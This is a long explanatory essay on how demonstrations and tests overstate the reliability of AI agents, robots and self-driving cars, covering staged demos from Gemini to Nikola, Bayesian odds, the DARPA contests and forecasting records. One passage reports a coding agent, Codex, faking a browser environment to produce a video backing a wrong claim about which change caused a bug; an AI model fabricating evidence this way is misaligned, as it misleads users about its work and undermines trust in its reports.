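Developers have understandable reasons for not running all these tests. Running a single benchmark one task at a time can take weeks, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). METR makes about 1,000 runs for each model and needs at least one to two weeks, partly because several people check the runs that may involve cheating. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times as written and once in each of five rewordings. That comes to about 1,900 runs per model, ten times as many as a single pass through both benchmarks. Longer tasks take more time still. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, so the 300 or so runs without a failure needed to show 99% reliability would take about 200 hours of machine time.

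Those 200 hours of testing can be run in parallel, so computing time alone is a weak excuse for a company about to sell an agent to thousands of customers. Human checking is a more serious constraint, because renting more computers doesn't speed it up. How much testing is sensible also depends on how the agent will be used. A programmer who reviews every change can tolerate an agent that sometimes behaves differently on the same request, and variety may be welcome in brainstorming.

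Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models will make separate reliability tests unnecessary only if they never fail. But high accuracy short of that would still make a separate test of consistency less useful, because under the consistency formula a model that succeeded in 99% of runs would have to score at least 0.96 for consistent outcomes. At 80% accuracy, the level of the best agents on the tracker, the minimum is only 0.36, so accuracy reveals little about consistency. Even at 99%, accuracy doesn't show whether the remaining failures are harmless formatting errors or deleted databases.

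Users also adapt to a tool's weaknesses. Someone who works with the same coding agent every day learns which requests it handles well and how to phrase them, so a test with random wordings may overstate the failures that person will see. Devin's customers probably benefited from this. But people can work around only the failures they can predict, and the testers at Answer.AI could not predict Devin's. A customer who contacts an airline's agent once to change a flight has no chance to learn its weaknesses.

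## How have demonstrations been staged?

The maker of a staged demonstration knows something the audience doesn't, whereas a badly designed test usually misleads the people who wrote it too.

All demonstrations need some preparation. Starsky's team drove the Florida route for two months before the unmanned run, which is ordinary rehearsal. The company also told reporters that a remote driver had steered at the start and end of the run. Other companies have gone further, and the table ranks their practices by how far they depart from an ordinary run.

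| Practice | What the maker does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Selection and editing | Picks a favourable task or changes how the recording looks | Gemini, Devin |
| Prepared conditions | Fits the system to one route or task beforehand | Tesla's 2016 video |
| Hidden operators | Has people control part of what the machine does | Optimus |
| Human labour sold as automation | Has people do work that customers credit to software | Nate, and disputed claims about Just Walk Out and Builder.ai |
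| Fabrication | Shows an ability the machine does not have | Nikola |

The order is a poor guide to honesty, since a lightly edited video with a false caption is more deceptive than a robot that a company openly teleoperates.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google promoted its new AI model with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". A person drew a duck, played a game with a map and made a coin seem to disappear, while Gemini appeared to comment in a friendly voice. The video made it look as if the model could follow live video, understand speech and answer immediately.

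Gemini did not do what Google's demonstration video showed. Google told the BBC that it made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", according to *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. The model also answered in text. *Google's Multimodal Challenger* adds that the video left out some of the prompts.

Deseret News (2023) credits the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson with bringing this to wide attention. But Google had explained its method in a blog post published at the same time as the video, and the video's description said that Google had sped up the responses. The video had 1.6 million views, and many viewers probably never read the post.

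Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president responsible for its chatbot, insisted a few days later that "all the prompts and the model responses are real" (Fortune, 2023). That may be true, but Google's staff had chosen the still frames the model saw. To follow a coin trick on live video, a model has to notice for itself which half-second matters. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* accepted that most product demos involve some editing, but argued that a "hands-on" should show how the product actually works.

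### Devin's freelance job

When Cognition launched Devin in March 2024, the company wrote that it had tried giving the agent real jobs on Upwork, a freelancing site, "and it could do those too!" In the accompanying video, Devin wrote and debugged code to run a computer-vision model. A viewer would have inferred that Devin could take a stranger's job posting and deliver what the customer wanted.

prog.world's *Devin AI* points out that the video itself shows someone searching for the job. The article doesn't object to picking a favourable example, which is common practice, but says this is hard to reconcile with presenting Devin as able to do any task.

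A more damaging critique came from a programmer with 35 years' experience who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs. He compared the video with the job posting and the public code the job involved. The customer had asked for instructions on setting up the model, but Devin wrote code instead. It also fixed errors in some files that did not exist in the public code. He concluded that Devin had created those files and was correcting its own mistakes, though a viewer who didn't check would have taken each fix as a sign of skill.

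80 Level reported the critique as an accusation of lying. The critic mainly argued that Devin did different work in the video from the job the customer had posted, and he did not show that the work on screen was fake. The mismatch is still a serious fault in a video meant to show Devin doing customers' jobs.

### Tesla's prepared route

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through the suburbs south of San Francisco. The opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and added, "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, dictated that text, according to internal emails described in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023). Musk also tweeted that the car used "no human input at all". A viewer would have inferred that Tesla's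 software could drive on ordinary streets and would soon be in customers' cars.

The fullest account of the filming comes from Ashok Elluswamy, an engineer on the project who later ran Tesla's Autopilot software. He testified in July 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, Tesla first made a 3D map of the route from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took over during test runs, and the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside. TechSpot's *Tesla's director of software admits 2016 Autopilot demo video was staged* quotes him as saying that Autopilot then had "no traffic-light-handling capability", although the car in the video obeys traffic lights.

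Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, found 182 disengagements (driver takeovers) in 550 miles in Tesla's filing with California for 2016. Nearly all of them occurred in four cars over one long weekend in October, and Harris suspected that Tesla had been filming. A commentary published by Consumer Watchdog states that Tesla did most of this driving to get advertising footage and that it was raining. Stumpf (2023), in *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*, puts the October driving at 530 miles, with a driver taking over about every three miles.

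If the interventions were independent, a car that needed one every three miles on average would complete a five-mile drive without help about one time in five. In 530 miles, a team could attempt such a drive about 100 times and expect around 20 clean runs, each of which would look flawless on film. The actual number of attempts is unknown because some of the miles may have been driven for other purposes.

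Some headlines called the video "faked", a word Electrek (2023) questioned. The word goes too far if it means a person secretly drove the car in the footage, because Elluswamy's reported testimony doesn't say that. Engineers had fitted the software to one route, and the car then drove it. But the caption didn't mention this preparation or the failed runs, so viewers couldn't tell from it whether the car could drive anywhere else.

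The evidence emerged slowly. Harris wrote about the odd October figures soon after Tesla filed them. In 2021, anonymous former employees told The New York Times about the mapping and the crash. Reuters reported Elluswamy's testimony in January 2023, more than six years after the video appeared.

### The robots at Tesla's party

In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots mingled with guests at an event near Los Angeles. Tesla employees elsewhere oversaw many of the robots' conversations, people familiar with the event told Bloomberg (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Guests could easily have assumed that the robots understood them and chose their own replies and gestures. Bloomberg's sources also said that the robots walked without outside control.

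Humans remotely operated Tesla's Optimus robots at its Cybercab event. Tesla did not advertise this, though one robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous", according to Fortune (2025). Even professional investors missed it. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) quotes Gene Munster, a fund manager, as saying he had been "fooled". Dan Ives, an analyst, wrote after the event that the robot was potentially much closer to reality than people had thought.

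Fortune relays a report that Musk's late request to include the robots may explain why they were teleoperated. Telling guests about the operators, however, would have taken no engineering time.

*Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024) includes comments from the roboticist Christian Hubicki, who divides robot control into pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated. The Tesla event shows why viewers should apply these labels to each action separately, since a single robot can walk autonomously while a person controls its hands or speaks for it.

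Other humanoid makers have been more open. When 1X Technologies began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it told customers that its staff would remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Buyers could decide whether to let a stranger see into their homes, and they had no reason to mistake an operator's skill for the robot's. AgiBot's use of teleoperated humanoids to collect training data is equally unobjectionable, because it doesn't depend on anyone believing that the robots work alone.

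In October 2025, Musk made a more specific claim, saying that the movements of an Optimus shown practising martial arts were "AI, not tele-operated". A viewer can't confirm that from a clip, and even if it is true, the robot could have been repeating a single well-practised routine.

### Nate's purchasing assistants

Nate was a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it could buy goods from any online shop "without human intervention". A customer tapped once, and the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the card and delivery details, and complete the order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* says that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre instead completed the purchases by hand, and that the share the app automated was "effectively zero percent".

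Nate raised more than $40 million, and prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors it needed people only for "edge cases". Investors would expect any honest company to have some of those, so the claim would have made the human workers seem normal to anyone who heard about them. Saniger allegedly kept the real automation rate on a restricted dashboard and told employees it was a trade secret.

Customers had little chance of discovering this, because a purchase arrives the same way whether a person or a program made it. In 2022, the technology news site The Information first reported the use of human labour, according to Fortune (2025). Prosecutors announced the charges in April 2025. Saniger pleaded not guilty that December, and a court released him on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Prosecutors must still prove the charges.

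### Just Walk Out and the people who checked the bills

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers pick up goods and leave, then charged them automatically. Many shoppers presumably thought cameras and software alone worked out the bill. In May 2023, The Information reported that people in India were reviewing sales. According to the reporter's figures, quoted by Retail Insight Network, the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. Amazon disputed the figure of 700.

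The Information's report spread widely only in April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out from its American grocery shops. Many people repeated a cruder version, in which over 1,000 workers watched shoppers live. *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* quotes Amazon as calling it "untrue" that the technology relied on "human reviewers watching from afar". According to the article, it was more likely that people had reviewed recordings afterwards to get the bills right. The Information complained that online media had distorted its story.

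Amazon's denial therefore rebuts the popular version of the claim better than the original one. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* describes the remote staff as labelling video to train the system and reviewing cases where it had failed. By that account, software processed purchases first and people corrected its errors, which is very different from what prosecutors allege about Nate. Shoppers who were billed correctly lost nothing, but a retailer considering the system to save on cashiers would have wanted to know how often staff reviewed purchases.

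The reviews may also not be why Amazon removed the system from its grocery shops. One executive said that customers with large baskets wanted to see their total as they shopped, which a smart trolley could show them. In *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024) that a popular theory of its demise was "overblown". Both men worked for Amazon, but the point about large baskets is plausible whatever the review rate was.

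### What Builder.ai did and didn't fake

Builder.ai, a start-up backed by Microsoft, sold app development that it advertised as AI-driven. After it went bankrupt in 2025, news sites around the world reported that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India. The Pragmatic Engineer interviewed several former engineers and concluded in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* that this was false. The company had built a code generator that ran on Claude and other language models.

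The company did employ many human developers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of its app-building was automated. That report was about the company's marketing at the time, and it doesn't show that people later posed as a chatbot.

The better-documented problem in 2025 was Builder.ai's revenue figures. Bloomberg reported that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from about $220 million to about $55 million. An investor misled by the first figure would have been wrong about how many customers were paying, even if the code generator worked as advertised. The story about the 700 engineers was easier to remember and drew attention away from the accounts.

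### Nikola's hill

Nikola was developing electric and hydrogen lorries. Its best-known video is the clearest case of a company showing an ability that its machine lacked, although Nikola did not claim that the lorry drove itself. A 2018 Facebook post presented the clip as the Nikola One lorry "in motion". One investor found it "very convincing" and bought $100,000 of shares after the company went public in June 2020, according to an article in the records of the House Judiciary Committee (2026). General Motors, which owned Cruise at the time, announced a $2 billion stake in Nikola that September.

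Two days later Hindenburg Research published a report on the company. Hindenburg was a short seller, an investor that profits if a company's share price falls, so it had reason both to look hard and to exaggerate. It said that Nikola had towed the lorry to the top of a hill and filmed it rolling down. According to Engadget's *Nikola founder Trevor Milton receives a full pardon from President Trump*, Nikola replied that it had never said the lorry was driving under its own power. This was close to an admission, though "in motion" was literally accurate.

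Despite the careful wording, a jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, on three counts of securities and wire fraud in 2022, after a trial in which prosecutors made the video a centrepiece, according to Transport Topics' *Nikola Founder Trevor Milton Receives Full Pardon From Trump*. Prosecutors also argued that Milton had lied about nearly every part of the business, so the conviction didn't rest on the video alone. The judge sentenced him to four years, but he stayed free on bond during an appeal, according to Axios' *Trevor Milton, convicted Nikola founder and Utah entrepreneur, pardoned by Trump* (2025).

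President Trump pardoned Milton in March 2025, the month after Nikola filed for bankruptcy. Prosecutors had just asked the judge to order $680 million in restitution to shareholders, and Engadget reports that the pardon made such an order impossible. The Securities and Exchange Commission later dropped its civil case, according to Gizmodo.

### When is a demonstration of a goal honest?

Elluswamy defended the Tesla video by saying it was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could already use. This defense has some merit, because companies have to raise money and hire engineers before a product exists, and an early prototype can show what to aim for. Carmakers exhibit concept cars every year without deceiving anyone, since visitors know they can't buy them.

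The defence works only if the maker tells the audience that it is looking at a goal. SiliconANGLE (2023) objected that the Tesla video never does this. Musk understood the distinction. In an email quoted by Carscoops, he told the team that it was fine to "hardcode some of it" for a demo, since a later software update would supply the production code. He added that the public would hear that "this is what the car *will* be able to do". A caption with those words would have been honest, but the one Musk dictated was in the present tense. It appeared just as Tesla was telling buyers that its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving.

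Google has a better defense because it published its method on the same day as the video. A company trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to do that, so carelessness or wishful editing seems more likely than fraud. But the disclosure belonged in the video, where the people it misled would have seen it. By 2025 Google's assistant could hold a live spoken conversation about what a phone's camera showed, so the goal was realistic. The 2023 video was still inaccurate, and a developer who had planned a product around live video that December would have had to wait.

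Even when a video is honestly labelled as a goal, it may be poor evidence that anyone can reach that goal. A car following a mapped route with some hard-coded behaviour shows that engineers can make a car follow that route. The difficult part is removing the map and the special code, and the video did not show that engineers could do this.

Rehearsal becomes deceit when the maker hides something it knows would change the audience's mind. By that test, practising a route is harmless if the maker discloses it. Hiding a human operator is a problem even if the robot really does walk. Secrecy is useful evidence of what the maker knew. If Saniger did restrict access to the automation dashboard and invent reasons for doing so, as prosecutors allege, he understood that investors would care about the automation rate.

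The defence that a claim only described a goal is weakest when a company has said that its product already works. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that in August 2026 a federal jury in California convicted Japheth Dillman, the founder of a cryptocurrency start-up, of deceiving investors by telling them that its automatic trading platform was running. Dillman could have lawfully described the same platform as a plan.

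## How much should a demonstration change one's estimate?

A viewer can work out how much a company's video should matter without knowing how the company made it. The viewer compares how likely such a video would be if the system were dependable with how likely it would be if the system were not.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes a simple form with odds:

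odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A ratio close to 1 barely changes the odds, however impressive the evidence looks.

### One robot, three hypotheses

Suppose a company has built a robot that loads dishwashers. The robot is either dependable, succeeding in 99% of runs, or fragile, succeeding in 50%, and each run is independent of the others. A buyer thinks one in five robots like this is dependable, so the buyer's odds that this one is dependable are 1 to 4.

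The company announces a single run in advance, and the robot succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or about 2. The buyer's odds that the robot is dependable rise to about 1 to 2, which is a probability of about one in three.

If the company instead films ten takes and releases the best, a dependable robot will almost certainly produce at least one good take, and a fragile robot will do so 99.9% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 1.001, so the buyer's estimate of the chance that the robot is dependable should stay at one in five.

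The selected video still helps to rule out a hopeless robot that succeeds 1% of the time. Such a robot has only about a 10% chance of producing a good take in ten tries, so the fragile robot is about ten times as likely to produce such a video. A demonstration can therefore be good evidence that a task is possible but poor evidence that a system does it dependably.

Viewers often can't tell whether they are watching the first take or the best of ten. If they consider the two equally likely, a dependable system is about 1.3 times as likely as a fragile one to produce the successful demonstration they see.

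| What the viewer learns | 99% against 50% | 99% against 90% | 50% against 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unselected success | 2 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| A success picked from ten takes | 1.001 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Ten unselected successes | 900 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | Overwhelming |
| One unselected failure | 1 to 50 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 2 |

Ten unselected successes would almost settle whether the robot is dependable or fragile. They do little to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 90% one, which matters more to a buyer who wants to leave the robot unattended. It takes about 32 successes in a row to favour 99% over 90% by 20 to 1, and about 330 to favour 99.9% over 99% by the same margin. The number of successes needed grows roughly tenfold with each additional nine, as it does under the 3/*n* rule.

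One failure can offset the evidence from many successes. If a robot succeeds 24 times and fails once, the odds that its true success rate is 99% rather than 90% barely change. If the company leaves out the failure, the 24 successes favour 99% by about 10 to 1.

### When more runs add little

These figures assume independent runs. A fragile robot might succeed every time in half of all kitchens and fail every time in the other half. If the company films ten runs in one randomly chosen kitchen, ten successes favour the dependable robot by only about 2 to 1, the same as a single run. Filming one run in each of ten randomly chosen kitchens would restore the ratio to 900 to 1. Real systems partly follow this pattern of consistent success in some settings and consistent failure in others, as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks.

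Easy conditions have a similar effect. If the fragile robot succeeds 98% of the time with plastic plates and an empty machine, each success gives a ratio of only 1.01. Footage of a hundred successes in a row would look like an endurance test, but it would favour the dependable robot by less than 3 to 1.

A buyer can also learn from what a company declines to show. Suppose 80% of companies with dependable robots publish a count of every attempt, but only 20% of those with fragile robots do. A company with a fragile robot is then four times as likely to leave out the count. If hardly any company publishes such counts, a missing one means little. None of the companies that Senator Markey questioned would say how often people intervene, not even Waymo, so their silence doesn't help outsiders tell a good system from a bad one, though a published figure would.

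### What makes a demonstration informative

A demonstration is informative if a fragile system would probably fail it. Such a system is more likely to fail when outsiders set the tasks, ideally after the makers have finished the system, because the makers then can't pick the cases that work. The makers should announce the number of attempts beforehand and report all of them. They should disclose any human help, since an operator can make a fragile robot look as good as a dependable one. The conditions should vary as much as they will in use.

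Software agents can now produce misleading demonstrations themselves. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in mid-2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. The agent named a change and supplied a video in which the feature worked before it and failed after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the claim was wrong. The agent had built an artificial browser environment that faked the failure. It could have made the same video about any change, so the video's likelihood ratio was about 1. Luu needed only one manual test to discover this, and the next change the agent named was the right one.

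### The DARPA driving contests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran three driverless-vehicle contests that met most of these conditions. It described them in a report to Congress (DARPA, 2006) and a ten-year review (DARPA, 2014).

| Contest | Course | Started | Finished | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | 7.5 miles |
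| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | Stanford, in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a former air base | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon, on time and traffic rules |

DARPA allowed no one in the vehicles during its races and banned remote control. In 2005, it kept teams out of the race area from late July and revealed the route two hours before each start. In 2007, according to DARPA's account, teams had the map in advance but received their list of checkpoints only five minutes before launch.

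DARPA also published the distance each finalist covered in 2005, including the vehicle that went only one mile. These full results are much better evidence of progress than the winner's run alone, because the winner is picked out because it did best. If each of the 23 vehicles had had a one-in-ten chance of finishing, at least one would have finished 91% of the time, but five or more would have finished only about 7% of the time.

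The 2005 qualifying rounds show how much a team can hide by choosing which run to show. DARPA gave 43 teams at least three attempts at a 2.5-mile test course. Twenty-three teams, more than half the field, finished at least one run and could have released a video of it, but only five finished all three.

Videos helped DARPA choose which teams to test. Its staff scored 136 five-minute submissions, and the scores correlated significantly with how the vehicles later performed in the desert, though a good score didn't mean that a vehicle would finish. At least two technical staff members judged each video against fixed criteria, including the vehicle's sensors. Many entries were also close to hopeless at that stage, and even hand-picked footage can separate a hopeless vehicle from one that sometimes works.

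The contests were less useful for predicting how reliable vehicles would be in service. DARPA told Congress that the 2005 finishers had "conclusively" shown driverless vehicles could cross rugged ground at militarily useful distances and speeds. That was a fair claim about what was possible, and DARPA added that safe operation in all environments remained a challenge. By the 3/*n* rule, one clean run of 132 miles shows only that a vehicle probably fails less than once every 44 miles.

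Congress had set a goal of making a third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The examples of military progress in DARPA's 2014 review were still development projects, such as Oshkosh Defense's TerraMax vehicle for the Marine Corps.

The 2007 race added traffic, but professionals drove the other cars, and a chase car with a stop control followed each robot. *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened* lists seven collisions and near misses between robots. Even if all 11 robots had driven their full 60 miles, that would be one incident every 94 miles. In three of the near misses, DARPA staff paused robots by radio, at least once just in time to prevent a crash.

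MIT's car was involved in five of the seven incidents, including both collisions, and still finished. Its software treated an object as moving only if its speed exceeded 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), because a lower threshold would have made too many stationary objects seem to move. In one collision, the software classified a slowly advancing robot as stationary, and the car tried to squeeze past it. A spectator who knew only that the car had finished would have missed this serious weakness.

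Some contestants were cautious about what finishing the 2007 race showed. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, by Campbell, How and Murray, draws mainly on their experience of the race, but it also describes long-term research problems that engineers still had to solve.

The speed of improvement was misleading too. In the 19 months between the first two contests, the best distance rose from 7.5 miles to at least 132, a rate of tenfold every 15 months. At that pace, a vehicle would have driven a million miles between failures by about 2010, but Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public until 2020.

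### From a good ride to a service

Karpathy's near-perfect ride through Palo Alto in about 2014 was weak evidence for the same reason. If the ride was ten miles long, a car that needed help every 100 miles would have done equally well nine times in ten. The ride therefore favors a car that needs help every million miles over that one by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The first public driverless rides came about six years later, and Waymo took another six years to reach half a million rides a week.

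Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that he was now "extremely unimpressed" by demos. He thought somewhat better of demos that visitors can interact with than of prepared ones. The ratios support that ranking, because it is harder for the makers to select what is shown when a visitor chooses what to try.

In the same interview, Karpathy predicted that agents would be able to do the work of an employee or intern in about a decade. He said they "just don't work" in that role, although he used coding agents daily and found them impressive. By January 2026 he was writing most of his code by giving agents instructions in English, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In a February post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

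Karpathy's ten-year forecast could still prove right despite his February remark, because a general office worker needs abilities that a programming tool doesn't, such as learning continuously on the job. But his view of coding agents had changed within four months. According to a June 2026 Caixin report, he later joined Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. He now has a commercial interest, but he made the remark before the move.

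The programmer Simon Willison had a similar experience with Claude Code, which Anthropic introduced in February 2025. At first he had to correct it too often for it to save him time. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) dates the improvement to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, after which the agent's first result was generally right. That was nine months after Claude Code's launch and 20 months after Devin's launch video.

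The comparison with cars depends on when one starts counting. Before he joined Tesla in 2017, Karpathy worked at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, a project he now calls "way too early". Useful agents took more than eight years to arrive after that project, while driverless taxis took more than 30 years from the earliest self-driving demonstrations in the 1980s.

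It also depends on what counts as working. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, while most programmers still check what an agent produces. In a 2026 interview summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that he couldn't remember when he had last corrected an agent, but that looking at the code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack". One agent had matched customers' payment accounts to their Google accounts by email address, which fails when a customer uses a different address for each. Coding agents had a shorter lag than robotaxis partly because they had a lower threshold to cross.

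Failed demonstrations can mislead too, because they go out of date. In August 2026 Willison asked two leading models to build a game, and both results were dull. Willison cited this in a September talk to reassure people that designing something fun was still a human skill. By 20 October, Claude Opus 5.5 had turned another of Willison's games from boring to "deeply entertaining" after 12 hours of playtesting and rebalancing. The August failures were sound evidence about the models Willison had tried but a poor guide to those available two months later.

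### The forecasting record

Many forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

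| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
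| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Todd expected more progress than most forecasters on both tests but still greatly underestimated it. Todd attributes this partly to treating a rise from 10% to 12% as equivalent to a rise from 2% to 4%, when under steady proportional growth the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

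Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) looks much worse for the optimists. By early September, four of the five predictions it had settled were misses, including one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The two records are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the Ledger but as a small error for Todd. The Ledger's record also covers only five predictions, and the site deliberately collects the most prominent ones.

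Most of Todd's examples concern what AI can do at all, or how often it passes a test, so they don't show that forecasters underestimated dependability as much. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Revenue is better evidence of use, since it means that customers were paying for the systems sooner than expected. The misses also all come from one period of unusually fast progress, so they are weaker evidence that people underestimate technology than the same number of independent misses would be.

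Forecasts of investment can be wrong even if doubts about reliability are sound. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall because companies were struggling to find a product that customers needed. Investment instead roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, according to State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*. Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its value 19 months earlier.

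The report's writers concluded that they had confused whether investors would fund humanoids with whether the robots were dependable. Investors were paying for the chance that better AI models would make humanoids useful, and didn't need proof that existing ones were. A funding round is therefore weak evidence of dependability, since investors may back a fragile robot almost as readily as a dependable one. The writers now want to see whether customers renew, how much they use the robots, how often people have to step in and how much maintenance costs. Those figures would be stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio well away from 1.

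### Which fields have a short lag?

Karpathy told Patel that the gap between demo and product is widest where failures do the most harm. This explains much of why the gap is wider for a robotaxi than for a programmer's experimental app, but it can be wide for software too. As he pointed out, a mistake in production code can expose the personal data of millions of people. The lag is short for coding that a reviewer checks or that has low stakes, but it should be longer for agents that change live systems unattended.

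When work is easy to check, customers can discard bad results before they do harm, and developers can train models on the task by using an automatic check to identify successful attempts. Karpathy said this is why models improve fastest at mathematics and programming. He complained that a model able to restructure 100,000 lines of code would still advise him to walk to a car wash, even though he would need to bring the car.

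Checking is more valuable when retries are fast. If a reliable test can pick out a good result from ten attempts, and the failed attempts have almost no consequences, the customer gets a dependable service from a fragile system. The best-of-ten video, which was nearly worthless to the buyer of a dishwasher robot, would then show roughly what the customer gets. Retries can't make a robotaxi dependable in this way, because a failed attempt can be a crash.

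Improvements in base models also shorten the lag between a demo and a dependable product, as they did for Devin. Karpathy's early web agent failed because it had no language model to build on. Claude Code became reliable for Willison when Anthropic released a better model for it to run on. Self-driving companies, by contrast, had to fund much more of their own progress.

Some delays have nothing to do with the system's abilities. Karpathy also mentioned law, insurance and public reaction. People have stopped Waymo cars by placing traffic cones on them, and he asked what the equivalent would be for software agents.

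Coding agents have had all four advantages and robotaxis almost none, so comparing them can't show which advantage matters most. Household robots may provide a better test. General AI models are improving quickly at controlling them, but a person has to clean up after a failed attempt, and a heavy robot that falls can injure someone. If base models matter most, dependable household robots should follow the first convincing demonstrations within a few years. If the consequences of failure and the speed of retries matter more, the delay should be closer to that of driverless cars.

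## How far can founders' explanations be trusted?

Unlike a forecast, a founder's explanation of a failure can't be tested directly, because nobody can rerun the company with one cause removed. Readers have to judge it indirectly, by asking what the founder stood to gain and whether later events fit the account.

*Differing perceptions of new venture failure* (Zacharakis, Meyer and DeCastro, 1999) compared how founders and venture capitalists explained why new companies had failed. The founders acknowledged that causes inside the company had contributed, although attribution theory, a branch of psychology about how people explain events, predicts that founders will blame their own failures on circumstances. The investors blamed outside causes. Both groups were more likely to blame internal causes when the company was someone else's.

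In that study, founders blamed outside causes less than investors did. This may be because investors who blame the market avoid admitting that they chose a bad company. But the study was exploratory, and founders who are frank with a researcher may be less frank in a public post. Seltz-Axmacher of Starsky, Bolte of K-Scale and Lennon of Ollie all gave mainly financial or outside reasons for closing.

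Outsiders tend to make the opposite mistake. One reader commenting on Crowe's article about Starsky's closure blamed the team's lack of experience, and another wrote "Giving up too quickly!" Neither mentioned the collapsed funding round or the trucking recession, although the article reported both.

Reporters also shape the explanations that reach the public. *Misfortunes or mistakes?* analysed the stated causes in 389 accounts of failure from seven major American newspapers between 1999 and 2001, separating founders' mistakes from misfortunes outside their control. This method shows how a culture makes sense of failure, but not necessarily why the companies failed. The dot-com boom also collapsed in those years. The downturn affected nearly every internet company, so it couldn't explain why one closed and its rival survived.

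Many failures are hard to classify as either mistakes or misfortunes. K-Scale's failed funding round looks like a misfortune, but the company's managers had chosen to build a robot that needed expensive tooling.

Accepting blame doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Venture Failure, Stigma, and Impression Management* (Shepherd and Haynie, 2011) uses self-verification, the idea that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if that view is unflattering, in its theory of how founders manage their image after a failure. A founder who feels guilty might therefore accept too much blame. The more useful parts of a confession are details that former colleagues could contradict, such as Xu's statement that K-Scale's engineers fitted sensors without calibrating them.

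### Which accounts reach the public

Most failed companies publish no explanation, so the published postmortems can be unrepresentative even if every one is honest. Suppose unreliable products cause half of all failures, but only 10% of founders whose companies failed that way publish a postmortem, compared with 30% of founders whose companies failed for other reasons. Unreliability would then be the stated cause in only a quarter of published postmortems.

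The founders who publish are probably unusual. Those who plan to start another company have a reason to write, and those facing a lawsuit may prefer to keep quiet. Seltz-Axmacher could also count on an audience because Starsky had made the first unmanned highway run.

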